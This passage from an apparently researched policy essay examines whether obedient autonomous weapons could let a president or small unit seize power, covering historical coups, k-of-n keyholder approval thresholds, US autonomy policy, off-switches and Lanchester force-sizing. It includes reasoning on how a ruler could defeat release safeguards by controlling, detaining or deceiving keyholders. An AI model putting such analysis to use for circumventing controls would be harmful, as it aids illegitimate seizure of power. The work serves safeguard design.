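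Wagner's fighters also did what their leader wanted. They entered the southern Russian city of Rostov-on-Don, occupied a military headquarters, and sent a column towards Moscow. The fighters shot down several military aircraft, and few ground troops tried to stop them. But no significant part of the army joined them, and Vladimir Putin denounced the mutiny as treason on television. Yevgeny Prigozhin, Wagner's leader, accepted a deal brokered by the president of Belarus and turned the column around, by his account about 200 kilometres from Moscow. He died in a plane crash two months later. Machines would also have obeyed the order to turn back. A unit that answers to one person depends on that person's nerve, and its opponents need to threaten or bargain with only that person.

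Obedient machines would have helped the Niger mutineers of 2026 a little, because some of the mutineers surrendered after talks. The mutineers would still have faced the guard and its allies without help from the rest of the army.

Of the five attempts that didn't succeed, only the South Korean one failed mainly because of reluctance within the force sent to carry it out. It was also the only one in which a sitting president used a small part of the armed forces against the legislature, as in the self-coup described at the beginning, so the low count is less reassuring than it may seem. The other four were rebellions against the people in charge, and rebels need others to change sides in a way that a president may not.

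Automation could also deprive a small unit of soldiers who might join it. The successful groups in the table grew as other soldiers sided with them. Samuel Doe, a master sergeant, began the Liberian coup with 16 other soldiers, who entered the presidential mansion and killed President William Tolbert. Much of the rank and file shared their resentment of the elite that had long ruled the country, and the army soon backed them. In Ghana, Jerry Rawlings had already led the country once and was popular among ordinary soldiers, many of whom joined him during the day. Other units resisted, and Marshall's *Coups d'Etat in Africa, 1946-2004* lists 50 deaths.

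Soldiers joined Doe and Rawlings partly because they saw the two men as their own. A president using machines could not rely on their having former classmates in other regiments or grievances in common with the soldiers there. Human officers could still join him out of ambition or because they expected him to win. But if few did, the unit would have to carry out every task with the machines it started with, whereas none of the four successful groups had to rely on its starting force alone.

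### Which small coups people remember

Small coups that succeed become famous, while most that fail are soon forgotten. Suppose 100 small groups try to seize power and ten succeed. If historians record every success but only one in five of the failures, their books will describe ten successes and 18 failures. A reader would put the success rate at 36%, when it was really 10%. (These numbers are invented.)

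Marshall's list gives an idea of how much the success rate depends on which failures are counted. It contains 296 events in Africa, including 81 successful coups and 125 failed attempts, which gives a success rate of 39%. The list also contains 37 plots that the authorities discovered before anyone acted. Counting these as failures lowers the rate to 33%, and adding the 53 coups that governments alleged lowers it to 27%. The lowest figure is probably too pessimistic, because governments may have invented some of the alleged coups. But no list can include groups that gave up before anyone found out about them.

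Doe took over Liberia with 17 soldiers, but that example alone would give a misleading picture of how often coups succeed. Marshall's list records a failed attempt two days after Doe's and another the following month. Of its 13 Liberian entries between 1980 and 2003, only two are successes. In Ghana, Rawlings failed to take power in May 1979, succeeded three weeks later, and led a second coup in 1981. The list doesn't give the number of participants, so it can't show whether the failed groups were smaller than the successful ones.

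Presidential guards have failed too. Burkina Faso's guard took power in September 2015 and lost it within about a week, after the rest of the army moved on the capital. In Niger in 2023, the rest of the army gave way to the guard, but the Burkina Faso case shows that a well-armed guard cannot count on this.

All nine cases here are well documented because they were dramatic or recent, so the four successes among them are not a reliable guide to the odds of success.

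The four successes also came in favourable circumstances. Liberia's and Ghana's armies were small and divided, so a few dozen people could make a difference, which they could not have done in an army of half a million. None of the four countries was a long-standing democracy. South Korea's government in 1961 was less than a year old, and Niger's first handover between elected presidents came only two years before the guard turned on Bazoum.

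Most of the large army Park faced was at the border with North Korea, and many of Niger's troops were far from Niamey when Tiani acted. Comparing each small unit with the country's total armed forces therefore makes both coups look more daring than they were. The relevant comparison in the first hours was with the forces that could reach the capital and had someone willing to order them there. Tiani's 700 to 2,000 soldiers were a small part of Niger's military but the strongest force in Niamey.

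## Whether the checked arsenal can be released against the new unit

When Burkina Faso's presidential guard seized power in 2015, the rest of the army could march on the capital without anyone's permission. The 9,000 gated machines in the invented example need five approvals before they can act, whether the president wants them to clear the parliament building or the speaker wants them to defend it.

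A check that stops a ruler from using an arsenal may therefore also stop everyone else from using it against him. Since he already has 1,000 machines of his own, he needs only three people to do nothing, while his opponents need five people to act.

### How many must agree and how many can block

A release threshold of k of n means that at least k of the n keyholders must approve a release. The blocking group is the smallest number of keyholders who can stop a release by withholding approval. If n − k people hold out, the other k can still go ahead, so blocking takes n − k + 1. With a threshold of five of seven, the blocking group is three. The threshold and the blocking group add up to n + 1, so raising one lowers the other unless more people receive keys.

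Suppose each of the seven keyholders is willing and reachable with probability 0.8, independently of the others. (This number is invented too.) The chance that at least five approve is

21 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2² + 7 × 0.8⁶ × 0.2 + 0.8⁷ ≈ 85%.

That might describe a foreign attack, when the president is on the same side as everyone else. In a self-coup the president won't approve, so five of the other six keyholders must, and the chance of release falls to 66%. If he also controls the defence minister, all five remaining keyholders must approve, and the chance falls to 33%. If he controls the chief of the general staff as well, the four who remain are too few to release the force.

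In many countries the president appoints both of those officials. The five-of-seven safeguard then lets the president and these two subordinates veto the use of the 9,000 machines against a force of their own.

Lowering the threshold to three solves that problem, because even if the ruler controls three keyholders, the other four can gather three approvals 82% of the time. But it also lets the ruler release the arsenal with his own three keyholders, which is worse because he no longer needs a separate unit.

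The general condition follows from the two ways of failing. Let c be the number of keyholders the ruler controls. He can't use the arsenal alone if c is smaller than k. The others can use it without him if at least k of them remain, so k can be at most n − c. Both protections hold only if

c < k ≤ n − c.

A threshold k can give both protections only if the ruler controls fewer than half of the keyholders (c < n − c). If he controls three of seven, only a threshold of four gives both, and the arsenal can then be released against the new unit only when all four of the others authorize it, which happens 41% of the time.

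The table gives the chance that the keyholders outside the ruler's control can release the force.

| Release threshold | Blocking group | Ruler controls none | Controls 1 | Controls 2 | Controls 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 5 | Over 99% | 98% | 94% | 82%, but the ruler can release it too |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 97% | 90% | 74% | 41% |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 85% | 66% | 33% | Never |
| 6 of 7 | 2 | 58% | 26% | Never | Never |

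A 41% chance could still deter the attempt. A ruler who stands to lose four times as much as he could gain, like the officer in the earlier calculation, needs to be more than 80% sure of success. A ruler who expects to go to prison after leaving office has less to lose and may accept much worse odds.

A threshold of four of seven looks better than five of seven in every column of the table, but the table leaves out deception. A ruler who has three keyholders on his side needs one more approval at a threshold of four and two more at five. Suppose he invents a foreign attack, and each of the other four keyholders has a 10% chance of believing him and approving release. He then gets the arsenal released 34% of the time at a threshold of four, but only 5% of the time at five. A designer can't dismiss this possibility, because Turkish officers told a similar lie to their own conscripts in 2016.

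Adding keyholders helps if the ruler can't control the new ones. With a threshold of six of eleven and three controlled keyholders, the other eight can release the force 80% of the time, and the ruler is three approvals short of the threshold. But if he gains control of five of the eleven, all six of the others must approve, and the chance drops to 26%. So how keyholders are appointed and removed matters at least as much as how many there are.

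### Why refusals come together

The calculations so far treat the keyholders' decisions as independent, but in a coup the same things affect all of them. They watch the same broadcasts, hear the same rumours, and may depend on the same telephone network. If one learns that soldiers have arrested another, the rest will probably learn it too.

After one night of South Korea's 1961 coup, the president was unwilling to approve a counterattack and the prime minister was in hiding. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters cut the telephone lines at Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday home, and the officers who carried his nuclear briefcase went back to Moscow.

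Suppose each keyholder is 95% likely to be willing and reachable on three days out of four, and only 35% likely on the fourth. The average is still 80%, but this clustering lowers the chance of getting five approvals from seven only modestly, from 85% to 76%. Where all five of five must agree, it raises the chance from 33% to 58%, because people who tend to refuse together also tend to approve together.

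Clustering would be a minor problem if coups came at random, but a coup itself causes a bad day. On such a day, the chance of getting five approvals from seven keyholders is only 6%, and the chance that all four of four approve is under 2%. More keyholders wouldn't help, because each is more likely to hold back than to approve. The chance of getting four approvals from seven is 20%, and the chance of getting six from eleven is only 15%. Designers would learn very little about how keyholders would respond during a coup from a peacetime drill in which 80% of them respond.

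A ruler also finds it easier to keep people from approving than to make them approve. He can block a judge's approval by detaining the judge or cutting off communications, but to use the arsenal he needs the judge to take part. Let a be the number of approvals he can obtain and b the number he can prevent, including those of his own supporters. The condition becomes

a < k ≤ n − b,

and some threshold satisfies it only if a + b is smaller than n. Suppose the president can count on himself and the defence minister, and can also put two other keyholders out of reach. Then a is two and b is four. A threshold of four now fails, because only three people are left to approve. A threshold of three still works, though it needs all of them.

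This is a reason to set the threshold lower than a simple count of loyalists would suggest. It holds only if the ruler can't force someone he has detained to give an approval. If he can, *a* also rises to four, and no threshold gives both protections.

### Time, lawful command and the capital

Even willing, reachable keyholders may be too slow. Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt in 2024 lasted about two and a half hours before the lawmakers voted, and a more obedient force might have succeeded in less time. Seven people in different buildings have to confirm that the reports are true, reach one another and prove their identities to the system. If that takes six hours, the president's machines may already be inside parliament, perhaps with lawmakers as captives. The keyholders would then have to decide whether to attack an occupied building, which is much harder to approve than defending an empty one.

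The keyholders also have to decide who may lawfully command the machines after release. If the machines answer to the normal chain of command, the president, who heads it, could order them to stand down. A release against the president therefore has to name another commander and set out what that person may do. Unless the law settles this in advance, the keyholders must improvise it during the crisis, while the president accuses them of treason.

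Removing a president from office would resolve the doubt, but it is slow. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to remove Yoon, even though his attempt had already failed. In the first hours of a self-coup, the person accused of breaking the law is usually still the lawful head of state.

Even a keyholder with no legal doubts might hesitate to start a battle in the capital, as Niger's service chiefs did in 2023. Attacking with gated machines would spare the keyholders' own soldiers, but it could still kill people living nearby. The president can exploit this hesitation by using little force. If his machines have only locked a building and sent protesters home, whoever orders the first attack appears to be starting a civil war.

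### The nuclear precedent

Designers of nuclear command systems have worked on a similar conflict for decades. They want the weapons always to work when the proper authority orders their use and never to work otherwise, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma. Locks and extra approvals help prevent use without a proper order, but each one can also fail and block a genuine order.

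The United States has made different compromises for different weapons. In the 1960s it began fitting coded locks to nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use them without a code from higher command. But President Eisenhower had already authorized some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. American missile submarines had no locks that needed an outside code until the 1990s, largely because a submarine might lose contact in a war. The navy instead required several crew members to act together. Britain still gives its submarine commanders sealed letters from the prime minister, to be opened if the government has been destroyed.

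The nuclear case is less helpful for a self-coup. In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The officers who must act in pairs confirm that the order is authentic, and nobody higher up has a say in whether it is wise. Designers worried about "always", the requirement that weapons work whenever their use is authorized, because a foreign enemy might kill the president or cut communications. They therefore made it easier for people loyal to the president to act. Keyholders facing a self-coup instead need a force that works when the president is trying to stop it.

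American officials have dealt with doubts about a president informally. In the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual orders from the White House. This may have added a second approver as a safeguard against wrongful use ("never"), but it had no clear legal basis and did nothing to ensure that weapons would be used when properly ordered ("always").

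Nuclear weapons also have few small uses, while a gated force can do anything from guarding a door to fighting a battle. Its designers could set a different authorization threshold for each task, which nuclear planners mostly could not do.

### What US rules require

No published US rule requires more than one person to approve a particular use of an autonomous weapon. The main policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires that such weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

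Three officials must approve each new type of weapon before formal development: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three must approve it again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. At each stage the threshold is three of three and the blocking group is one, so any one of the officials can stop the weapon.

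On paper this is stricter than five of seven, but all the reviewers work under the president. Once they have approved a weapon, they have no say in when a commander uses it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need if any one of the reviewers requests it. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defense secretary to give notice of such waivers, which adds scrutiny without requiring anyone else's approval.

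An American president who ordered 1,000 more machines of an approved type might not need a new review. A Department of Defense directive requires one for a modified weapon only if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially. Guarding a president in the capital would probably count as a new mission. Reviewers would then check whether the machines work as their commanders intend, and lawyers would check whether acquiring them is legal. Under the directive, none of them would have to consider how much force one person could command.

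Officials sometimes make the policy sound stricter than it is. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". An article on the defence site War on the Rocks rejects that language as confusing, because people exercise judgement when they authorize force, before the weapon is deployed. The article adds that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. One human is enough to satisfy the policy on either reading.

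In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires a review every year after that. The update is to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that respect the chain of command, which the memorandum defines as the designated succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". The memorandum doesn't specify who would judge whether a president's objective is lawful, and it doesn't call for a second approver.

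Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of hastily revising the directive, including less testing and less room for human judgement. The 90-day period ended on 3 September. No revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules.

Congress may turn part of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would codify the existing review, the Arms Control Association reports. It would also require that operators can supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control. The draft bars the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it does not require several people to approve the use of other autonomous weapons. The full House had passed its own version by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important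 Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Later that month Congress was still considering safeguards, Price (2026) reported in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*.

A law would be harder for a president to withdraw than a directive, though someone would still have to enforce it. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports that a congressional watchdog found military AI projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines.

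### Dividing the command

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and limit how much of it one person can direct. In the example, this might mean splitting the 9,000 machines into three forces of 3,000, each with its own keyholders. If each force has an independent 41% chance of being released against the president's unit, there is a 79% chance that at least one is released. Separate suppliers would make it less likely that one fault or hidden loyalty disables all three.

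The unit would then often face 3,000 machines instead of 9,000, but the ruler would have three sets of keyholders to try to win over. If he has a 10% chance with each set, he has a 27% chance of gaining at least one force, which would quadruple the number of machines he commands. Dividing the arsenal therefore makes him less likely to gain all of it but more likely to gain some. Division also helps less if the keyholders of all three forces live in the same city and fear the same people.

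The US military is moving towards consolidation. Hegseth plans an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. It is due to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Consolidation has ordinary military benefits, such as buying cheap drones faster, and a headquarters that buys machines and trains their operators can't necessarily order them all into action. But the more authority it gains to do so, the further the arrangement departs from Forethought's advice.

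### Court vetoes and off-switches

Giving a court a veto over every release would help against misuse by a ruler with many loyal keyholders, but it would also let a single institution block any release. A president who could intimidate the judges, or merely keep them from meeting, could then disable the whole arsenal. A court is more useful if it can decide who lawfully commands, for instance by ruling that the president has lost the right to give orders and naming who commands instead. It would have to do this within hours.

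With an off-switch, the keyholders could deactivate the president's 1,000 machines without sending the other 9,000 to fight them. They would probably approve this more readily than an attack, since switching off a machine kills nobody and can be reversed. Those reasons would also justify a low threshold, perhaps two of the seven keyholders.

A low threshold for turning machines off is dangerous, though, if the same switch covers the whole arsenal. The president and one ally could turn off the 9,000 machines and leave the unchecked unit as the only automated force in the country. In a war, two bribed or frightened keyholders could disarm the state. A designer could reduce both risks by limiting the switch to machines operating inside the country and requiring more approvals to disable many at once.

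The US Department of Defense currently requires that trained operators be able to turn systems off and that any system showing unintended behaviour can be deactivated. These requirements do not address a machine that closes a legislature on the president's orders, since it is doing what its commander intended and its operators answer to that commander.

A supplier could hold a switch outside the chain of command, but the White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or stop them from using it. A company with such a switch, or anyone who hacked the company, could disarm troops in the middle of a war. The memorandum doesn't mention a switch held by judges or legislators.

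The greater difficulty is that a president who leaves the approval requirement out of a contract can also leave out the off-switch. Either safeguard works only if it covers every armed machine the state buys and someone outside the president's control inspects the machines before they enter service. A legislature could refuse to pay for any machine that lacks the safeguard. The president would then at least have to break the law openly to omit it, and would have to do so before the unit existed.

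### A separate rule for defence

The threshold for release could also be lower for a narrower task. Suppose the two judges and two legislative leaders could send gated machines to guard parliament and the courts for 48 hours if any three of them agreed. The machines could act only against other armed machines that entered those grounds. With the same 80% chance for each person, at least three of the four would approve 82% of the time. The president and his two appointees would have no vote, so they could neither block this release nor authorize it themselves.

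US policy has a loose parallel. The Department of Defense exempts some supervised weapons from senior review if they only defend bases, vehicles or vessels and attack equipment rather than people. It also expects autonomous weapons to stay within the time and area their commanders intend, so limits of this sort are already a normal design requirement. However, the exemption only affects which weapons need review and does not let anyone outside the chain of command deploy them.

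A defensive rule would be easier for the keyholders to approve than a general release, because they would be placing guards at a door rather than ordering an attack on the capital, and the president's unit would have to fire first. The rule could also name the commander in advance, so nobody would have to choose one overnight.

A power for judges and legislators to deploy the machines could still be abused, because both sides in a constitutional crisis say they are defending the constitution. Legislators might use the machines to protect themselves from a lawful arrest or to keep control of their building after losing an election. The limits on time, place and target reduce the potential harm. In the United States, the power would probably also conflict with the president's role as commander-in-chief, so creating it might require a constitutional amendment.

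The group of four is also easy to block. If the president controls one member, the other three must all approve, and the chance of approval falls to 51%. If he controls or detains two, the group can't act. Because a self-coup would target these people, the rule would work best if they could invoke it at the first warning, with the machines already stationed nearby. Only a few hundred machines might suit that role, and they would have to hold out against as many as 1,000.

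## How the two forces would compare in a fight

If the keyholders approve a release and some of the 9,000 gated machines reach the capital, where the president's 1,000 are already in place, the outcome depends on how many machines each side has and how good they are. The usual way to combine numbers with quality is to use two simple laws of combat that Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published in 1916. Military analysts still use them, although they fit real battles poorly.

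### Lanchester's laws

The linear law applies when a larger force can't use all its fighters at once. If two armies fight hand to hand in a narrow pass, each soldier at the front faces one opponent while the others wait. A side outnumbered two to one can then match its opponent if each of its soldiers is twice as good.

The square law applies when everyone can aim at the enemy from a distance. The larger force then fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. As a result, a side outnumbered two to one needs soldiers four times as good to match the larger one.

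In symbols, let x be the number of unchecked machines still working and y the number of gated machines still working. Each gated machine disables opponents at a rate r, and each unchecked machine at a rate er. Here e is the effectiveness ratio, meaning how much fighting value one unit of the new force has relative to one unit of the old. Under the square law, each side's losses depend only on how many opponents are firing:

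dx/dt = −ry and dy/dt = −erx.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives dy/dx = ex/y, so y² − ex² stays the same throughout the fight. The unchecked unit runs out of machines first if this quantity is above zero, and the gated force does if it is below zero.

Under the linear law, losses depend on the numbers on both sides. This also describes forces that fire blindly into an area, since they hit more when the area contains more targets. With a different constant r,

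dx/dt = −rxy and dy/dt = −erxy.

Now dy/dx = e, and y − ex stays the same.

Lanchester's square and linear laws can predict different winners for the same fight. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) compares a side that has twice as many units with one whose units are three times as effective. The larger side wins under the square law, because two squared is more than three, but loses under the linear law, because two is less than three.

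### How many machines the unit would need

Let N be the size of the gated force and *a* the share of it that the keyholders release and that arrives in time. The number that actually fights is aN. Let n be the size of the unchecked unit at parity, where the two sides would wear each other out completely. (The letters *a* and n stood for something else in the discussion of keyholders.) Setting the constant quantities above to zero gives

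n = aN / e under the linear law, and

n = aN / √e under the square law.

Suppose a gated force has 100,000 machines, and an unchecked unit has machines that are each four times as effective. If the whole gated force arrives, the unchecked unit needs 25,000 machines to match it under the linear law, or 50,000 under the square law. If only 2% arrives, because the keyholders authorize a small release or most of the machines are too far away, the unchecked unit needs 500 or 1,000, respectively.

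| Share that arrives | Gated machines in the fight | Parity if e = 1 | Parity if e = 4 (linear / square) | Parity if e = 16 (linear / square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 100,000 | 25,000 / 50,000 | 6,250 / 25,000 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 / 10,000 | 1,250 / 5,000 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 500 / 1,000 | 125 / 500 |

Cutting the share from 100% to 2% makes the unchecked force needed 50 times smaller under either law. To get the same reduction through better technology, each unchecked machine would have to be 50 times as effective as a gated one under the linear law, or 2,500 times as effective under the square law.

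Under the linear law, halving the share of the gated force that arrives promptly helps the ruler as much as doubling the effectiveness of his machines. In practice, the share usually matters more because it can vary more. It can fall from 100% to almost nothing overnight if a few people withhold approval, whereas machines 50 times as effective as those bought a few years earlier would be extraordinary. Technology matters most when nearly the whole gated force arrives promptly, since the ruler then has no other way to make up for his smaller numbers.

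The president's 1,000 machines are of the same types as the 9,000, so e is one. The two sides are equal if only 1,000 of the gated machines, or 11%, arrive. If all 9,000 arrive together, they destroy his unit and lose 56 machines under the square law, or 1,000 under the linear law. To match all 9,000, his machines would need to be nine times as effective under the linear law, or 81 times as effective under the square law.

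The gated force is also weaker if its machines arrive at different times. Suppose the president's 1,000 machines are four times as effective and the square law holds. In a single fight, 2,000 gated machines can match them. If the gated machines come in batches of 500, and each batch fights to the end before the next arrives, it takes 16 batches, or 8,000 machines. MacKay shows that, in general, a force that fights in ten equal parts, one after another, has only a tenth of the strength it would have fighting together. Keyholders who cautiously released a few machines at a time could therefore lose most of the arsenal to a unit they could have beaten easily. Dividing the arsenal among three commands carries the same risk if they respond at different times.

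The small guard for parliament would have this problem from the start. If 300 gated machines defended the building against 1,000 similar ones, the square law predicts that they would disable only 46 attackers before all 300 were lost. To hold out, they would need a position that made each machine 11 times as effective under the square law, or about three times as effective under the linear law. A guard of that size could delay the president, but it would probably need reinforcements to win.

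Human soldiers might strengthen the gated force. In MacKay's version of the square law for mixed forces, a force's strength is the square of its total number multiplied by its average effectiveness. If 1,000 soldiers, each half as effective as a machine, fought alongside 1,000 gated machines, the combined force would be worth about 1,730 machines. That is more than the 1,500 their individual effectiveness adds up to, because the soldiers also draw fire away from the machines.

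A ruler can't plan around the average share of the arsenal that would be released, because he would face either all of it or none. In the earlier example, with a threshold of five of seven and the president withholding his own approval, the chance of release was 66%, so an average of 5,940 of the 9,000 machines would be available. A unit of 6,000 would outnumber that average but would still lose whenever the keyholders approved a full release. Whenever they didn't, 1,000 machines would do just as well, so the other 5,000 would help the president in this fight only by frightening the keyholders out of approving.

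### How well the laws fit real battles

The square law's best-known success is the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945, for which researchers have 36 days of daily figures on American troop strength. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 analysis in which the square law accounted for 99% of the variation in the data. But the linear law accounted for 90%, so even this battle doesn't distinguish the two laws very clearly.

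Both laws do much worse in large land battles. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) tested them against daily records from two of the largest battles of the Second World War, along with a logarithmic law in which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers. None of the three fitted particularly well, and none consistently fitted better than the others. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) had already concluded that neither the linear nor the square law fitted the Ardennes data.

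*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reviews these attempts. For Kursk, each law explained only about 10% of the variation in losses. The figure rose to about 80% when researchers split the battle into phases, such as attacks on prepared defences and withdrawals. But simply using the average loss in each phase worked equally well, so most of the improvement came from knowing what each side was doing at the time.

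Pincombe and colleagues found that each side's daily losses at Kursk correlated with the size of its own force, not the enemy's. One possible reason is that commanders sent more soldiers where they expected heavier losses, though the researchers doubt that this explains the pattern. They also found that for most of the battle, the amount of ammunition German soldiers fired was unrelated to how many of them were present. The number of soldiers was a poor guide to how much fighting they did, and the same could be true of machines.

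No comparable data exist for battles between automated forces, only simulations. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) simulates a defence against a swarm of 50 attackers whose weapons outrange the defenders'. The defence needs about 52 machines with one way of representing losses and about 65 with another. When the simulation leaves out the effect of losses on the defenders' performance, a much smaller force seems sufficient. A planner who knew everything about the machines could therefore still misjudge the force needed by a quarter or more by choosing the wrong equations.

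For these reasons, the parity figures illustrate how the quantities interact but can't forecast who would win. The laws assume that both sides can fight to the last, which may be truer of machines than of people. MacKay also gives a reason to take the lower, linear figures seriously. When a small, technically superior force is surrounded, it finds targets easily while its opponents can't make full use of their numbers, so the linear law may hold at first even with aimed weapons.

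One result doesn't depend on choosing between the two laws. MacKay describes a general version in which a force's strength is its effectiveness times its numbers raised to some power α, which is one for the linear law and two for the square law. Parity is then

n = aN / e^(1/α).

The share *a* has the same effect for every value of α, which changes only how much better technology matters. One analysis of many battles that MacKay mentions implies an α of 0.7. In the example with 2,000 gated machines and e = 4, this would lower parity to about 280. The formula fails only if the enemy's numbers make no difference, as in the logarithmic law.

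### What Ukraine's drone units show about e

The war in Ukraine provides the most evidence on how far unmanned machines multiply a small force. Ukraine has a separate branch for them, the Unmanned Systems Forces. In November 2025 its commander, Robert Brovdi, told President Volodymyr Zelensky that the branch made up 2% of the armed forces and accounted for 35% of the damage to Russian personnel and other targets, according to the President of Ukraine's *Development of the Unmanned Systems Forces and Domestic Drone Production* (2025). By June 2026 Brovdi was saying that it had 2.5% of personnel and caused about a third of Russian losses, RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs* (2026) reports. The branch aims for 5% of personnel and half of all hits, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026).

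By the June figures, a member of the drone branch accounts for about 20 times as many Russian losses as the average member of the rest of the armed forces. If e were 20, 100 unchecked machines would match 2,000 gated ones under the linear law, while under the square law it would take about 450.

There are several reasons not to use 20 as an estimate of e. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov put drones' share of battlefield strikes at over 95% (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), so drones flown by other branches must account for most of the hits the specialised branch didn't make. The comparison is therefore between a specialised branch and everyone else in uniform, not between people with drones and people without them. Everyone else includes other drone crews as well as cooks, drivers and instructors.

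The figures also come from the branch's own commander. According to Mukhina's *Ukraine's drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago* (2026), the branch counts only losses verified in Delta, the military's battlefield software. This is stricter than estimating, but it probably favours drones, which can film what they hit, over artillery crews, who often can't see their targets.

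The figures are also based on the number of people, but the formula requires the number of machines. *350,000 Targets Destroyed* (prm.ua, 2026) reports that the branch flew more than 1.65 million missions in just under a year and hit 350,000 targets, which is nearly five missions per target. A few people can do so much damage partly because others keep supplying them with machines.

Comparing drones with and without some autonomy gives better evidence about e. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. That is a 3.5- to eightfold improvement, and one Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 each. So an e of four is plausible between two forces with the same airframes and different software. Four is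 a rough upper limit, though, because reaching a target doesn't guarantee destroying it, and Steckler notes that precision remains low.

### Bombers that could not fire back

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with 117 drones launched from inside Russia. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, including about a third of Russia's strategic cruise-missile carriers. American officials estimated that the drones hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. Even on the lower estimate, a small number of cheap drones destroyed bombers that Russia no longer builds.

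Lanchester's laws don't apply to this attack, despite its seemingly enormous effectiveness ratio, because the bombers were parked and couldn't fire back. The attackers also needed a lot of time and many people. Zelensky said that the preparations took more than a year and a half and that each drone had its own operator.

A gated force awaiting approval may be in the same position as those bombers, and a much smaller unit might disable many of the force's machines in storage. The attack would reduce *a* before the keyholders met, and the unit would not have to match the whole arsenal.

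Designers could reduce this risk by storing the machines at several well-protected sites and letting some of them defend those sites without a general release. But machines scattered across the country take longer to gather, so fewer reach the capital in the first hours, and those that do may arrive in batches.

### Jamming, supply and people

Opponents can jam the signals between a drone and its pilot, so some Ukrainian units connect the two with a fibre-optic cable. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), cable-guided drones now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. These drones still need a pilot. A drone that navigates itself needs neither a cable nor a signal, but it has to recognise what it sees. Steckler reports that the best object-recognition software performs about 30% worse on the small computers that drones carry than in the laboratory.

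Such software also becomes less reliable in places unlike those where developers trained it. ARI, a US group that works on AI policy, warned in April 2026 that a targeting system in an unfamiliar setting can be confidently wrong without its operator noticing, and that adversaries will exploit this. A president's guard force would have an advantage here because it could train for years in the one city where it expected to operate. But if both sides had the same types of machines, each would have trouble telling its own from the enemy's.

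Drones can also destroy other drones. *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) reports that interceptors account for about 30% of the Russian drones that Ukraine brings down. A state that had spent years building defences against foreign drones could use some of those defences against a president's unit, if whoever controlled them was willing.

Supply may be the tightest limit on a small unit. Steckler estimates that Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, as many as the entire gated force in the invented example. At that rate, 1,000 machines would last less than three hours. Many of Ukraine's drones are single-use weapons on a very long front, whereas a president's ground robots might last for months if nobody attacked them. But in a serious fight the unit would soon need replacements, and the people who make and deliver them could stop. Slow funding can also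 limit a force. Brovdi told the Associated Press in August 2026 that his forces could hit seven times as many military targets in Crimea if Western allies sent their pledged funds more quickly.

According to Steckler, every unmanned system in use still requires at least one human pilot, and many need a whole crew. Drone swarms remain immature and also have at least one pilot in control. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and soldiers told Steckler that a new pilot takes about three months to become even minimally effective.

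If each machine needs its own pilot, the president must find 1,000 people willing to use the machines against the legislature, plus technicians to charge and repair them. The unit would be about the size of a large battalion, and its members could refuse orders as other soldiers do. If one operator could supervise ten machines, 100 operators would be enough, which is fewer people than took part in the largest of the three African coups that Forethought cites. If one operator could supervise 100 machines, the president would need only ten operators. The number of machines per operator therefore matters at least as much to a self-coup as how well each machine fights, because it determines how many people could refuse orders.

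Steckler expects autonomy to reduce the number of operators but finds that this hasn't yet happened in Ukraine. The study divides the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, which include training, testing, bureaucracy and manufacturing as well as technical problems. In 2023, for example, the Pentagon's Replicator programme promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, but it had delivered only hundreds by then.

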